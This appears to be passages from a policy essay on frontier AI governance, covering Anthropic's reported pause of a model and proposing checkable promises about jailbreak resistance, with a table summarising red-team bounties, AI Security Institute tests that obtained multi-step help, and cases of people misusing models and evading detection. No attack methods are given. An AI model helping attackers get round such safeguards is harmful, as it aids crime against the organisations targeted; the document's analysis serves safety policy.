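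*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident caused the delay. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that stopping AI development altogether is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. But he argues that companies need to slow down enough to manage the risks. He hopes competitors will follow Anthropic's example, and he wants laws that would block the training or release of very capable models until safety and security have improved to match.

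Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic announced the pause while facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Anthropic also can't stop other developers from releasing their own models, and GPT-6 Astra has been on sale since September.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little, or that a model too capable to release would eventually sell very well. Either way, the reaction weakens the argument that a company with shareholders can't afford to hold back a product. A year-long pause in which competitors took its customers would be a much harder test.

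### Promises that outsiders could check

Developers could make more precise promises than "robust" or "very expensive". They could state at least how much time and money it should take to find a universal jailbreak, and promise that any jailbreak should unlock only a few tasks. They could test both promises in advance by paying outsiders to attack the model. They could also publish how long hired testers used a working jailbreak before staff noticed, and how long staff then took to close the accounts and block the method.

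No developer can guarantee how long its restrictions will delay adversaries, because it doesn't control when a rival will publish an equivalent model. It can promise how long it will restrict its own model and how much it will spend on repairs in that time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* is suitably cautious in describing the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders have an advantage that may be temporary.

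The table compares these five promises using the evidence from the earlier tests, markets and incidents.

| Promise | Evidence so far | Attackers it should exclude | Attackers it may not exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost floor | Fairly good for the strongest safeguards: bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in 1,000 hours. No published test has matched a syndicate's resources. | Hobbyists and most lone professionals | Crime syndicates and states |
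| Limited breadth | Mixed: most testers of Fable 5 got help with single tasks at best, but the AI Security Institute got some multi-step work in about two days. | Beginners who need help with every stage of an attack | Gangs that need help with only one stage |
| Detection time | Weak: an extortionist used Claude against at least 17 organisations in 2025, and outsiders used Mythos Preview for at least two weeks. | Sellers who share a jailbreak with many buyers | Careful users who make few requests |
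| Revocation | Good for known jailbreaks and approved accounts, weak for ordinary accounts that cost a few dollars to replace. Impossible for stolen weights. | Intruders on approved accounts, once someone notices them | Buyers of new accounts and thieves who have the weights |
| Delay | Moderate: open-weight models trail by about four to seven months in cyber skills, but many software maintainers can't make repairs that quickly. | Criminals who rely on free models, until those models catch up | Insiders, weight thieves and anyone with a working jailbreak |
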